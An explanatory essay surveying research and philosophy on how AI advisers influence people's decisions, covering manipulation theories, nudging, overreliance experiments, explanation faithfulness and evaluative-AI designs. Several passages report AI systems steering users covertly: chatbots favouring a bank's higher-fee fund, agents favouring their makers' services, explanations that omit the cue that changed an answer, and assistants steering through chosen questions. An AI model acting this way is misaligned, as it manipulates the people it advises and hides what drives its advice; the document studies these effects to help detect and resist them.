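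Similarly, the version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude published in January 2026 says that Claude should not exploit people's psychological weaknesses or bypass their reasoning. If Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, it should treat that as a warning sign. The constitution also allows operators to restrict what Claude does for users, but not to turn it against users' basic interests.

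Outsiders can check some of this by testing the models. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 54 other models from eight companies. They found that their ordinary chatbot was about as sycophantic as the average model, and that sycophancy did not rise steadily in newer models. Catal and colleagues measured models' bias towards their makers' services with nothing more than access to the models.

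Hidden instructions are harder to check. *The Quiet Bundling* could isolate the effect of Claude Code because Anthropic also sells access to the model without it, but a bank's customers can't get a version of its chatbot that lacks the bank's instructions. Outsiders also can't repeat the study of Claude conversations on another assistant unless its maker gives them access. Sharma and colleagues have published their rating instructions, so other companies could run the same analysis on their own users' chats.

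## Is influence wrong because it is hidden?

Anthropic's rules for Claude treat influence that Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing as a warning sign. Many people share that intuition, but philosophers disagree about whether concealment is what makes influence wrong. If concealment is the only problem, telling people they are being steered solves it, and the book shoppers who saw "Sponsored" labels and still chose the promoted books would have little to complain about. Otherwise, a chatbot can disclose everything and still wrong the person it advises.

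### Manipulation as hidden influence

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence on another person's decision-making, a definition they reach by comparing it with persuasion and coercion. A car dealership manager who wants her staff to work late can persuade them by arguing that summer shoppers stay out later or by offering overtime pay. Both approaches appeal openly to the staff's own aims and leave the choice to them. If she threatens to fire anyone who refuses, she coerces them by removing every other acceptable option, but they still know why they are complying. If she has no authority to fire anyone, the same threat is manipulation, because the staff are acting on a false belief she gave them.

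Susser and colleagues consider a person autonomous when she acts for reasons she could identify and endorse if asked. This definition allows for outside influence, since nobody decides without it. A person who knows that someone is trying to influence her can take that into account. Hidden influence denies her that chance, so her choice is partly shaped by someone else's plan and she can't accurately explain why she made it.

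On this view, manipulation harms people even when it also benefits them. Suppose a man loves martinis but thinks he shouldn't drink. One evening his friends show him fine martinis and he gives in. Another evening, different friends secretly agree to post articles about alcohol and weight gain where he will see them, and he doesn't drink. Susser and colleagues say that only the second group manipulated him, even though they steered him towards the choice he thinks is better.

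The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that "hidden" is too hard to define. He asks whether a government that puts graphic warnings on cigarette packets must also explain the psychology that makes them work. Susser and colleagues reply that people rely on reasonable assumptions, such as that health officials want to discourage smoking. If the alcohol industry had paid for the warnings to turn smokers into drinkers, that assumption would be false and the influence would count as hidden. This standard is useful for AI advice. The woman with $1,000 to save doesn't need to know how a language model produces a sentence, but she assumes that her bank's comparison of two funds is meant to compare them.

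Susser and colleagues also require that someone intend the influence to be hidden. A coding agent that favours its maker's services only because of its training data would therefore steer programmers without manipulating them. In this article, they treat exploiting people's weaknesses, such as a tendency to accept whatever comes first, as the usual means of manipulation but not a strictly necessary one. Their companion article, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, includes such exploitation in its definition of online manipulation.

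Klenk and Hancock (2019), in *Autonomy and online manipulation*, argue that a person can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, so researchers would have to test whether manipulative technology reduces autonomy. It isn't obvious what they should measure. Over half of the analysts who worked with Anthropic's biased agent rated their recommendation as more their own than the agent's, but Susser and colleagues could reply that hidden influence produces a false sense of authorship.

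### Manipulation in plain sight

Robert Noggle's 1996 account of manipulation, as Susser and colleagues summarise it, doesn't require the influence to be hidden. On his account, our beliefs should ideally be true, our desires should aim at things we have reason to want, and our emotions should suit the situation. To manipulate someone is to push her away from these ideals, whether or not she notices. Noggle's example is Satan openly tempting Christ in the wilderness.

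Other philosophers give more ordinary cases. Anne Barnhill describes a father who keeps telling his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she visits New York, until she feels so guilty that she cancels the trip. Moti Gorin describes a worker who wants a promotion and openly tempts his rival, a recovering alcoholic, to start drinking again. Susser and colleagues treat both cases like the parade of martinis. They argue that a person who gives in either couldn't resist the pressure, and so was coerced, or could have resisted and acted on bad reasons. This seems inadequate, since a colleague who keeps offering drinks hasn't removed the option of staying sober, and "bad reasons" leaves out his role in supplying them.

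Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, objects more generally to the view that manipulation must be hidden. On that view, a car salesman who plays on a buyer's pride stops manipulating her as soon as she notices what he is doing. Whether he manipulates her would depend on how alert she is, and his success would seem to be partly her fault. Klenk also fears that the view would lead governments to try to educate the public when they should be restraining manipulators.

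Susser and colleagues offer a partial answer by distinguishing manipulation, which has to succeed, from manipulative practices, which a reasonable person would expect to result in manipulation. The salesman's pitch can be a manipulative practice even when it fails, and a regulator could forbid it without blaming any buyer. But the distinction doesn't help with the father in Barnhill's example, who never tried to hide anything.

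Klenk argues instead that manipulation is careless influence. Someone acts manipulatively if he wants another person to do, think or feel something and doesn't care whether his method reveals the reasons she may have for doing so. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, he later called this "indifference", because "careless" suggests laziness, and many manipulators are painstaking. His example is the reminders that the meditation app Headspace sends its users. The reminders are manipulative if the designers would keep them to increase use of the app even if the reminders didn't show users a reason to be mindful. If the designers would drop them in that case, they are not manipulative.

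Klenk doesn't treat manipulation as always wrong. Parents of small children often use whatever works because the children can't yet follow the reasons, and he suspects this is often permissible. His definition also covers much ordinary selling, so anyone who adopts it needs a separate argument about which manipulation to forbid.

### Three cases

Consider three things the bank's chatbot might do:

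- **Open guilt.** It says that its job is to sell the risky fund, then repeats that a mother who thought ahead would not settle for less, until the woman gives in.
- **A ticked box.** She has said that she wants to protect the money. Without mentioning it, the chatbot ticks the steady fund in advance because people tend to leave such boxes alone.
- **An honest argument.** It says, truthfully, that she can wait out a bad year because she won't need the money for ten years. It offers this argument because the bank earns a higher fee on the risky fund, which it doesn't mention.

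Applied to these cases, the accounts give different verdicts.

| | Susser and colleagues | Noggle | Klenk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open guilt | Not manipulation, because she sees it | Manipulation if the guilt doesn't suit her situation | Manipulation if the bank doesn't care whether guilt shows her a reason |
| Ticked box | Manipulation, because it is hidden and exploits inertia | Not manipulation, because she gets what she has reason to want | Manipulation, though perhaps harmless |
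| Honest argument | Manipulation if she reasonably takes the advice as neutral | Not manipulation unless it leaves her with a false belief | Manipulation if the bank would equally have used an empty slogan |

Whether making someone feel guilty counts as manipulation also depends on whose standards apply. Noggle uses the manipulator's idea of what is fitting, whereas Barnhill uses what objectively serves the target's interests. The father in her example thinks his daughter ought to feel guilty, so by Noggle's standard he may not be manipulating her. That standard is especially hard to apply to a chatbot, since it is unclear whether a language model has any view about how guilty a mother should feel.

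The honest argument is the hardest case. It resembles the coin-flip experiment, in which Claude gave the analysts real reasons for a randomly chosen method. Klenk's test covers only the reasons for the option being promoted, so an adviser could pass it by setting out those reasons carefully and never mentioning the case for the alternative.

Susser and colleagues' account better explains what went wrong. An expert's preference for a method is some evidence for that method if she formed it by looking at the data. The agent's preference came from a coin flip, so it was not evidence for anything. The analysts had no way of knowing this, so they couldn't discount the preference while still considering the agent's arguments. The companion article's narrower definition fits this case less well, because trusting a competent colleague's honest argument is hardly a weakness.

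Disclosing the fee would fix much of what is wrong with the honest argument. Once the woman knows about the fee, she can look for the case against the risky fund, and any influence that remains may be due to the argument being good. Disclosure would not fix the open use of guilt, because nothing about it is hidden. It therefore seems that advice can be wrong because it conceals something, or because it pressures people without giving them a good reason to choose as they do.

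### The defence of nudging

The ticked box is a nudge. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (Koralus, 2025) sets out Sunstein's defence of nudges before criticising it. Sunstein's main argument is that options always have to be arranged somehow. An employer with a pension plan can enrol people unless they opt out, leave them out unless they opt in, or make them choose before they can continue. Even when people are forced to choose, the wording or the order of the answers may sway them. Since every arrangement may have some influence, Sunstein thinks officials are allowed, and sometimes obliged, to choose a helpful one. His defence excludes manipulation and illicit aims, such as entrenching the current government, and he holds that officials have a duty to be transparent with citizens.

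Thaler and Sunstein's book on nudging also proposes a publicity condition, taken from the philosopher John Rawls, under which a government should not adopt a policy that it would be unable or unwilling to defend publicly to its citizens. The condition does not require officials to announce each nudge, so a nudge can be hidden from the person it affects and still pass. The bank could comfortably explain that it ticked the steady fund because the customer wanted to protect her money, but it would find it harder to explain that it had ticked the risky fund to earn a higher fee.

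The condition is weak when a company applies it to itself. A government has to defend its policies to voters who can remove it, while a bank can say that it "features selected products" and lose few customers. A company that feels no shame about a nudge can easily meet the condition. The condition also does not require that the people being nudged would agree to it. Susser and colleagues would still count a defensible but hidden nudge as manipulation if it exploits a weakness, and would weigh its benefits against a real loss of autonomy. They accept most of the nudges that Thaler and Sunstein recommend, because these are visible and help correct people's weaknesses instead of exploiting them.

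Koralus disputes that nudges are inevitable. Framing effects are harder to find than popular books suggest, and some of them shrink as people gain experience. He cites an analysis that found no evidence that nudging works after correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results. He also points out that a setting can influence people even if nobody designed it to. Many old cities grew without a planner, so it would be odd to call their streets urban planning. Similarly, a chatbot has to mention one fund first, but that doesn't mean anyone has to choose the order to sway the customer.

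### When everyone gets a different nudge

AI makes the problem more serious because it can tailor nudges to individuals and apply them to almost any decision. Sunstein sees an advantage in personalisation. Koralus describes research on warning labels for sugary drinks, which had only a small effect on people with poor self-control and a larger one on people who didn't need the help and disliked the labels. An AI could in principle show the warning only to those who would benefit.

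But Koralus argues that people can't hold anyone to account for a policy that each of them experiences differently. If one customer sees a warning and her neighbour doesn't, they have no shared experience to discuss. In the extreme case, everyone would get a general notice that their assistant "may contain nudges in the public interest", which he thinks would be about as useful as a cookie banner. This also undermines the publicity condition, because a bank that uses a rule to tick a different box for each customer has millions of policies and no single one to defend.

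Koralus also worries that people stop learning when others make decisions for them. Employees with guaranteed pensions had little reason to plan for retirement, and their habit of accepting whatever the employer provided became harmful when pension schemes changed. Automatic enrolment in an index fund may suit most people now, but it gives them no practice in noticing when it no longer does. An AI adviser that shaped many more decisions could have a much larger effect, because people discover what they value partly by making choices. However, Koralus doesn't estimate the size of this loss, and people who never get round to joining a pension plan don't learn much from that either.

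Koralus accepts that people may need AI's help, since as choices multiply, someone without help may be unable to act effectively at all. He proposes that AI help people inquire, as a good philosophy tutor does. The tutor makes sure that a student has faced the main questions about a subject but doesn't try to win her over to a particular answer. The aim is what Koralus calls erotetic equilibrium (from the Greek for questioning), a judgment that wouldn't change if the person considered more of the relevant questions.

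Koralus gives the example of a hurried customer on a food delivery app who would normally order fish and vegetables from a good restaurant nearby. A banner showing what is popular today makes him afraid of missing out, and he orders something else. He would not stick with that choice if he were asked a few questions about what he wants from dinner. In the savings chat, the kind of assistant Koralus wants would ask the woman when she needs the money and how large a loss she could bear, then leave the conclusion to her. She would control the assistant, keep her conversations private and be able to switch to a competitor.

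Lang (2025) makes the best reply to Koralus, though without addressing him, in a footnote to *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*. Lang doubts that a "Socratic" AI could be completely open about values, because something has to determine which questions it asks. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* shows how this could go wrong, with a shopping assistant that steered simulated customers through its choice of questions. Customers might find such steering especially hard to notice because they supply all the answers themselves.

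Koralus accepts that a tutor's own views affect which questions come up, and that a sophist can look like a philosopher. He answers that the system must itself be seeking the truth. Whoever builds it has to ensure this, and the woman can't tell from the questions whether they have. She can still give an unexpected answer, though, and she could compare the questions that two rival assistants ask. Koralus proposes a design but reports no experiment, so we don't yet know whether people would judge better with such an assistant or just get tired of the questions.

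### An adviser that remembers everything

Lang proposes an adviser that works from the user's values instead of a built-in creed such as utilitarianism. It would use interviews and perhaps her online activity to build one model of the user as she is and another of the person she wants to become. It would then give the advice most likely to narrow the gap between them. If a generous host serves meat to a user who hopes to become a vegetarian, the adviser would consider both that hope and her present habits.

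People's hopes change, so an adviser has to decide whether to hold a user to the values she started with or follow the ones she has now. Lang calls this the Anchoring Problem. If a user who gave up meat starts eating it again, she may have had a moment of weakness or she may have changed her mind. Lang's solution is "co-reasoning", in which the adviser points out the discrepancy and the two of them work out what it means. He expects her part in the discussion to protect her values from being hijacked.

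Queloz (2025), in *Dropping Anchor in Rough Seas*, objects that the adviser and the user are not equally powerful. In a passage that Lang quotes, he imagines the adviser telling the user that she felt differently on 132 earlier occasions and that her present view is an outlier. The adviser might be wrong, but the user would find it hard to argue with a system that remembers so much more than she does.

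Lang replies in *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors* that overwhelming evidence ought to be hard to resist. If thirty close friends and relatives gave her the same evidence, or she found the same pattern in her own journals, she should take it seriously.

This is a good answer if the dispute is about what she used to feel. It is less convincing if the dispute is about what she should value now, because a real change of mind looks like an outlier at first. We can't tell from the 132 occasions whether this is a lapse or a change, which is the Anchoring Problem again. The comparison with friends also makes the adviser look better than it should. She can question thirty people separately and notice where they disagree, and she can read any page of her journal. An adviser that searches her history for her decides which 132 occasions to mention,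 and that selection could be slanted even if every one of them is accurate.

Queloz's greater fear is that companies or governments will use such advisers to manipulate people. Lang answers that, once paired with a user, the adviser he describes would take in information only from her, so outsiders could not steer it. He admits that its designers would still have to build in some commitments, such as standards of evidence and a theory of how values change, and suggests that they may need to disclose these. He also admits that getting companies to follow the blueprint, and checking that they have, is a separate and difficult problem, but this problem was largely what worried Queloz. An assistant that remembers its users' hopes but also earns money from advertisers would not fit Lang's description, however personal it seemed.

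The two also disagree about politics. Queloz warns that a personal adviser could turn injustices into private challenges, for example by helping an underpaid worker to budget without ever questioning her pay. Lang thinks this depends on the user, since someone with political aims would get help with them. Queloz proposes that preventing domination should take priority over helping people fulfil their aspirations, that the public should be able to contest the norms advisers follow, and that some civic burdens should not be open to personalisation. Lang agrees that preventing domination should take priority and, with some reservations about democratic control, that the public should be able to contest the norms. He resists building in civic burdens, because an adviser that pushed political beliefs on its user would no longer be personalised.

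Users can run some checks themselves. The Scholarly Kitchen's *When Your AI Knows You Too Well* (2026), written for researchers, recommends asking a question before revealing which answer you favour, then revealing it and asking whether and why the analysis changes. It also suggests putting the same question to a personalised account and a temporary one. If the woman's usual assistant recommends the risky fund and a temporary chat recommends the steady one, her history may be affecting the advice, and she can ask which parts of it matter. If both recommend the risky fund, she learns less, because any instructions from the bank would apply to both.

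## Do recommendations and explanations help people judge for themselves?

An adviser that is open about its aim and right about the facts can still leave people worse at judging for themselves. This matters when the advice stops or is wrong, because people then have to rely on judgement they have not been using, though it may not matter while the advice stays good. How much people use their own judgement depends partly on the form of the advice.

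### Pointing to a decision or making it

*Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?*, by Poulidis, Ge and colleagues in INSEAD Knowledge, describes an experiment with about 300 chess players from 55 countries, including amateurs and 36 players with master titles. Chess programs are far stronger than any human, so the players had good reason to trust the advice. In some games, an AI tool showed players the best move at certain critical moments (an "action signal"). In others, it marked the same moments as critical without suggesting a move (an "attention signal"). In the rest, players had no help.

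Action signals improved the signalled move more than attention signals did. On the moves that followed, which players made without help, they made more mistakes and took longer to decide after an action signal, but played better after an attention signal.

Poulidis and colleagues call the decline the "uncharted waters" effect. They attribute it to reduced effort and interrupted thinking, and one player admitted to getting lazy and trusting the signals without calculating. The positions may also have contributed to the decline. A program may choose a move because of a continuation many moves deep, and a player who hasn't seen that continuation won't understand the resulting position, however hard he tries.

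If that is part of the problem, the adviser should fit its advice to what the player can handle. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026) tests chess advice that depends on the player's skill. In a preliminary analysis, the interventions for weak players were strongly associated with positions where the opponent's king was exposed, but those for strong players were not. This may be because weak players need help to finish an attack on an exposed king, which strong players already know how to do.

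Players in the chess experiment did better with either signal than with none, but even experts gained only a little over 70 percent as much from attention signals as from action signals. Weaker players gained less from attention signals. The experiment is therefore not a case against recommending moves. The article doesn't give the size of the later decline, so it is hard to say how often that decline would outweigh the benefit of a better move now. If the woman choosing a fund for her son's training had to choose only once, reliable advice to "take the steady fund" would probably serve her best. If she will be managing the money for ten years, being told "this depends heavily on when you need it" may teach her more.

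Attention signals can also mislead. Requarth (2026) points out in *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence* that when an AI highlights a problem in a draft, the writer starts thinking about that problem even if she rejects the proposed fix. He also describes a study of 50 professional mammogram readers, in which the six most skilled became significantly worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used automated detection. Six people are weak evidence, but the result would make sense if the tool drew their attention away from areas it had not marked. A bank could steer a customer toward one fund, without recommending it, by flagging only the other fund's weaknesses.

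### When an answer is always available

Judging well includes knowing when not to answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested this with deliberately wrong AI suggestions in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. They asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and let them leave any question unanswered. The researchers chose details that online texts rarely mention so that their AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, would get almost all of them wrong.

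In the first of the five experiments, people declined to answer 36 percent of the questions when they had no AI and 6 percent when they could consult one. The live model sometimes failed to respond, so the second experiment used recorded wrong answers instead. People then declined 44 percent of the questions without AI and 3 percent with it. In the other three experiments, some participants gained ten cents for a correct answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining.

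| | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Study 2** | | | | |
| No money at stake | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Money at stake | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| **Study 3, with a reminder of the stakes at every question** | | | | |
| No money at stake | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Money at stake | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| **Study 4, with AI answers shown automatically** | | | | |
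| No money at stake | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Money at stake | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Study 2 also measured confidence on a 100-point scale. With AI, confidence rose from 29.6 to 75.9 when no money was at stake and from 37.7 to 73.5 when money was at stake. People in Study 2 declined fewer questions even without AI, possibly because being asked about their confidence encouraged them to guess.

When money was at stake in Study 3, people without AI got about 32 percent of the questions wrong, and people with AI got about 76 percent wrong. Under the experiment's rules, that works out to an average loss over six questions of about 3 cents without AI and 36 cents with it, while anyone who declined every question would have lost nothing.

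Participants didn't know that the AI was wrong, so they may have been sensible to delegate to it, although Marcoccia and colleagues argue that its errors rule this out. Someone who expects an AI to know the colour of a football kit has little reason to say "I don't know" after asking it, so the fall in declined questions isn't in itself a failure of judgement. The fall in correct answers is better evidence that the advice displaced judgement. With no money at stake, correct answers fell from 27.5 to 9.2 percent across the three experiments, so some people must have dropped answers that they knew or would have guessed.

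Money made people more careful. In Study 3, it reduced the average number of questions on which they consulted the AI from 5.27 to 4.53 out of six, and they got more right although the AI's answers were the same. The researchers didn't record whether people who rejected the AI's answer had looked up the right one elsewhere, so online searches may explain some of the improvement. They had expected AI to weaken the effect of money on people's willingness to decline, but found no sign of this in any of the three experiments.

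The adviser behind the loss of accuracy in the table was deliberately bad, and a better model would have reduced accuracy less. When the researchers tried GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed on the hardest question but were often right on the others. A model that is usually right creates a different problem, because reviewers who go weeks without finding an error have less reason to look for one. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who found that organisations may have to spend more to motivate people to check an AI as it becomes more reliable.

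### Do explanations help people catch mistakes?

An adviser that gives its reasons should, in theory, make its mistakes easier to spot. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues tested this with MIT Solve, a platform that funds projects with a social purpose. They had 72 experts and 156 community members screen 48 real proposals for a global health competition. Screeners worked without AI, with a pass-or-fail recommendation from GPT-4, or with that recommendation and a written rationale.

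In the 2025 version of their paper, titled *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues report that screeners with AI were 19 percentage points more likely to decide as the AI recommended, especially when it recommended rejection. Screeners in both AI groups made better decisions than those who worked alone, but the rationales did not improve decisions further.

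A newer version, which Wright (2026) describes in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, found that recommendations improved decisions only when they came without a rationale. People who read a rationale were less likely to correctly reject a wrong recommendation, which the researchers call a productive override. They turned away more proposals that an expert panel thought should advance.

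People agreed with the AI roughly 75 percent of the time with or without a rationale, compared with 54 percent among people who never saw the advice, according to Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a consultancy's account of the study. The harm came from which recommendations people followed. The rationales also helped screeners stop some weak proposals, so a funder worried about wasting money might accept the trade-off. Applicants whose good proposals are rejected probably never learn that a persuasive rationale contributed to the decision.

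The effect of rationales depended on the kind of question. In *The Narrative AI Advantage* (2025), an earlier analysis of the experiment, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues distinguished objective criteria, which concern measurable facts, from subjective ones, which call for personal judgement. On subjective criteria, screeners followed the AI 12 percentage points more often when it gave a rationale. On objective criteria, the rationale made no significant difference. When the AI advised failing a proposal on objective criteria, screeners who clicked around more overrode it more often, particularly if they had a rationale. They may have clicked more because they already disagreed, but it is also easier to check a claim that a proposal lacks a working prototype than a claim that it lacks promise.

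Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* gives a similar reason why some explanations fail. It describes an earlier experiment in which people could check an AI's summary of a passage by reading the passage or by working through the AI's explanation. Both took about the same effort, so people accepted the summary. Helena Vasconcelos thinks people engage with an explanation when it is simpler than the task. By this reasoning, "the risky fund charges 0.9 percent a year, as the fee table shows" is useful because the woman can check the table, but three fluent paragraphs on long-term growth would take her longer to assess than the funds themselves.

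Explanations can also prompt people to override an AI without making their overrides more accurate. Texas McCombs' *When Should Humans Override AI?* describes research by Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues in which participants were 4.5 points more likely to reject a recommendation when its explanation highlighted gender than when it highlighted task-relevant factors. Participants suspected bias, but these overrides were no more accurate than the others.

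Sound reasoning from an AI may lead people to make less use of what they know and the AI doesn't. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) had 752 people act as hiring managers with an AI that showed no reasoning, a brief version or an extensive one. Seeing the reasoning made people trust the AI more and rely less on what only they knew. The woman may know, for example, that her son is thinking of starting his training two years early, but a thorough argument that assumes a ten-year horizon could make her less likely to mention it.

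Some people prefer not to see an explanation of AI advice. In a loan experiment by Alex Chan, participants acting as lending officers often chose not to find out why an AI had rated one borrower as riskier than another, although the explanation could have revealed the influence of race or gender. Rand (2026) reports in *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* that they were most likely to skip it when their bonus depended on repayment. An explanation therefore does little to protect applicants if only the lending officer can see it and has a reason not to look.

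### Are the stated reasons the real ones?

An explanation is faithful if the reasons it gives are the ones that produced the answer. Sarkar (2024) argues that language models don't really explain their output, because the text they produce when asked for an explanation doesn't accurately reflect how they computed it. Lane and colleagues took the same view of GPT-4's rationales, because the model generates both the recommendation and the rationale by producing plausible text.

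A tester can check for one kind of unfaithfulness without understanding the whole mechanism. They ask the model the same question with and without a particular cue, then see whether the answer changes and whether the explanation mentions the cue. For the bank's chatbot, the cue could be an internal note that the bank earns more on the risky fund.

Mention rate = changed answers whose explanation mentions the cue ÷ all changed answers

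Suppose the tester runs 200 customers' questions with and without the note, and the note switches the recommendation to the risky fund in 50 of them. If ten of those 50 explanations mention the bank's earnings, the mention rate is 20 percent. The other 40 customers read explanations about growth and time horizons, which may be accurate but leave out what changed the recommendation.

A model can give different answers to the same question, so the tester also has to repeat the question without the note and count how many recommendations switch anyway. A high mention rate applies only to the cue the tester varied. A chatbot could disclose every time that fees influenced its recommendation, but never mention that it also favours whichever fund the customer named first.

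The coin in Anthropic's experiment worked much like such a cue, since the analysts never heard about it. But the agent had been instructed to take a side, so the experiment can't show how often a model leaves out an influence on its own. In the tests of Claude Code, the model's written reasoning revealed such an influence in one run. One run is too few to estimate a rate, but a programmer who read that reasoning could have noticed the influence.

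An unfaithful argument can still be a good one. The woman can check whether she won't need the money for ten years, whatever led the chatbot to bring it up. Faithfulness matters more when she can't check the argument and relies on the chatbot's overall judgement, because she then needs to know whether the comparison or the fee produced that judgement. Many users are in that position. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, point out that language models don't guarantee a correct solution, so people have to use the reasoning that comes with an answer to decide whether to trust it.

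One way around the problem is to have the language model describe a calculation made by a separate program. For a credit score, the program can estimate how much the applicant's income, debts and payment history each contributed, and the language model turns those numbers into sentences. A developer can then check each sentence against the numbers, which nobody can do when a chatbot simply writes down why it prefers a fund. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) describes research by Martens and colleagues in which general users found such narratives more convincing than the raw output in about nine cases out of ten. Users also tended to understand the scoring model much better, as measured by objective questions, but the narratives did not affect whether they agreed with the AI's decision.

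### Deciding before seeing the advice

If seeing advice first stops people from forming their own judgement, they could record their answer before they see it. *To Trust or to Think*, cited in *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), reports that "cognitive forcing functions", design features that make people think before they accept an AI's answer, can reduce overreliance. Asking people to give a reason may be enough. A group led by Renée Richardson Gosline found that people behaved differently when they had to state their rationale before acting, and that this didn't slow them down much, according to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *2026 Annual Conference Report* (2026).

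Deciding before consulting an AI only partly protects people from its influence. Anthropic's analysts often switched methods when the agent argued against a choice they had already made. But writing the decision down first leaves a record. If someone writes "30 percent in the risky fund" before the chat and chooses 60 percent afterwards, she and anyone who later reviews the decision can see the change.

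The safeguard could also make people too stubborn. Marcoccia and colleagues cite older research in which people who received advice moved only about a third of the way towards it, although averaging it with their own view would have been more accurate. If the woman starts at 30 percent and a good adviser recommends 80, moving a third of the way would take her to about 47 percent, while averaging would take her to 55. An organisation that introduces this safeguard should count the good advice that people reject as well as the bad advice they resist.

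The other drawback is the extra effort. Chess players slowed down when they got an attention signal. Customers might not want to, judging by the popularity of sycophantic assistants for personal dilemmas. A bank that asks for a written answer before giving advice may lose customers to one that doesn't. Making the step optional would help only people who realise they need it, and knowing about AI doesn't seem to guarantee that. Requarth describes a study in which people used ChatGPT to solve problems from the US law school admission test. Those who knew more about AI were more confident in their performance but worse at judging it.

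### When a recommendation helps

Emergency medicine gives the clearest reason not to replace recommendations with alerts and questions. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) tested AI support for time-critical medical decisions with trained clinicians. The clinicians diagnosed more accurately when the system gave them both a synthesis of the available information and a recommendation. A recommendation that contradicted their first impression often made them reconsider. The synthesis alone may not have had the same effect, because people in a hurry tend to look for evidence that supports their first impression.

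These clinicians had formed a view before they saw a recommendation that contradicted it, which may be why the recommendation prompted them to think instead of replacing their thinking. They could also ignore the recommendation, and sometimes decided wrongly after receiving a correct one. Poulidis and colleagues favour action signals when speed matters most, as when a system tells a pilot how to avoid a collision.

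Recommendations can also improve slower decisions. In Greubel and colleagues' fund experiment, far more investors picked the better fund when the bank's chatbot recommended it than when they had no advice. When the chatbot recommended the worse fund, the share who picked the better one fell by about as much.

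## How can advice be structured so that its user can revise it?

When an AI gives a recommendation with a paragraph of reasons, the user can accept or reject the recommendation but has no easy way to improve it. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) proposes "evaluative AI", which gives evidence for and against each option the user wants to consider and usually makes no recommendation.

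Miller compares two friends with equally good judgement. Bluster always tells you what to do, even when unsure, and defends the answer. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and points out reasons for and against it. In a survey during one of Miller's talks, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster. But people may not use the adviser they say they want. Miller cites research in which the designs that reduced overreliance most were also the ones people liked least.

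### Evidence without a verdict

Miller sketches a tool for diagnosing skin lesions that narrows seven possible conditions to three. If the doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, the screen shows that the lesion's location, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding support that diagnosis, while its asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour count against it. She can then examine melanoma in the same way. An ordinary explanation would give reasons only for the machine's own diagnosis. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a working tool of this kind for images of skin lesions.

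The design follows from how Miller thinks experts make good decisions. He cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who fixated on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did little better. The best trainees quickly settled on an idea and then looked for evidence against it. A tool that only provides reasons for its own recommendation gives such people little to test their own ideas with.

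Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested the approach with a system that estimated how strongly each piece of evidence counted for or against a hypothesis. People who used it made more accurate decisions and relied less on the AI than people who got a recommendation or only an explanation. Compared with people who got a recommendation, they were also slightly more likely to rely on the AI too little.

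Measuring only accuracy can miss some effects of an adviser's design. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) reports an experiment in which 290 people judged whether a theme was present, with no AI or with one of four kinds of AI help. The experiment separately measured how well people could tell when the theme was present and how readily they said yes. As the title suggests, two designs might produce equal performance but differ in how readily people say yes.

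Leaving out the recommendation won't always help, since the emergency clinicians in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* did better when they received one. Miller recommends evaluative AI for important, infrequent decisions where the person deciding is accountable and has time to explore. A parent choosing a savings fund fits that description better than a doctor in an emergency room. Miller also admits that people may ignore the evidence, as many ignore explanations, and that weighing it will probably take more effort than reading a recommendation.

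### Turning reasons into a score

A list of points for and against doesn't show how much each point matters, or what happens to the overall case if one of them turns out to be false. Computer scientists can represent this with a quantitative bipolar argumentation framework, a diagram in which each argument has a base score from 0 to 1 for how convincing it is on its own. Links show which arguments support or attack others, and a rule uses the scores and links to calculate each argument's final strength.

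One such rule is DF-QuAD, short for "discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate". Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, set it out in two steps. The first combines all the supports for an argument into one number, and all the attacks into another:

Combined support = 1 − (1 − first support) × (1 − second support) × …

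Attacks combine in the same way, and a side with no arguments counts as 0. The second step adjusts the base score:

If support is greater: final score = base + (1 − base) × (support − attack)

If attack is greater: final score = base − base × (attack − support)

If the two are equal, the base score does not change. The result always lies between 0 and 1, because a gain covers only part of the distance up to 1 and a loss only part of the distance down to 0. Similarly, two supports of 0.5 combine to 0.75, because the second covers half of the distance to 1 that remains after the first.

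Suppose an adviser recommends the risky fund to the woman saving for her son's training. The recommendation has a base score of 0.5, and the adviser recommends the fund only if the final score is at least 0.5. There are three arguments:

- **Support, 0.5:** the risky fund has grown faster in the past.
- **Support, 0.4:** she won't need the money for ten years.
- **Attack, 0.6:** the fund could be worth less than she paid when the training starts.

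The supports combine to 1 − (0.5 × 0.6) = 0.7. This is 0.1 more than the attack, so the final score is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55, and the recommendation stands.

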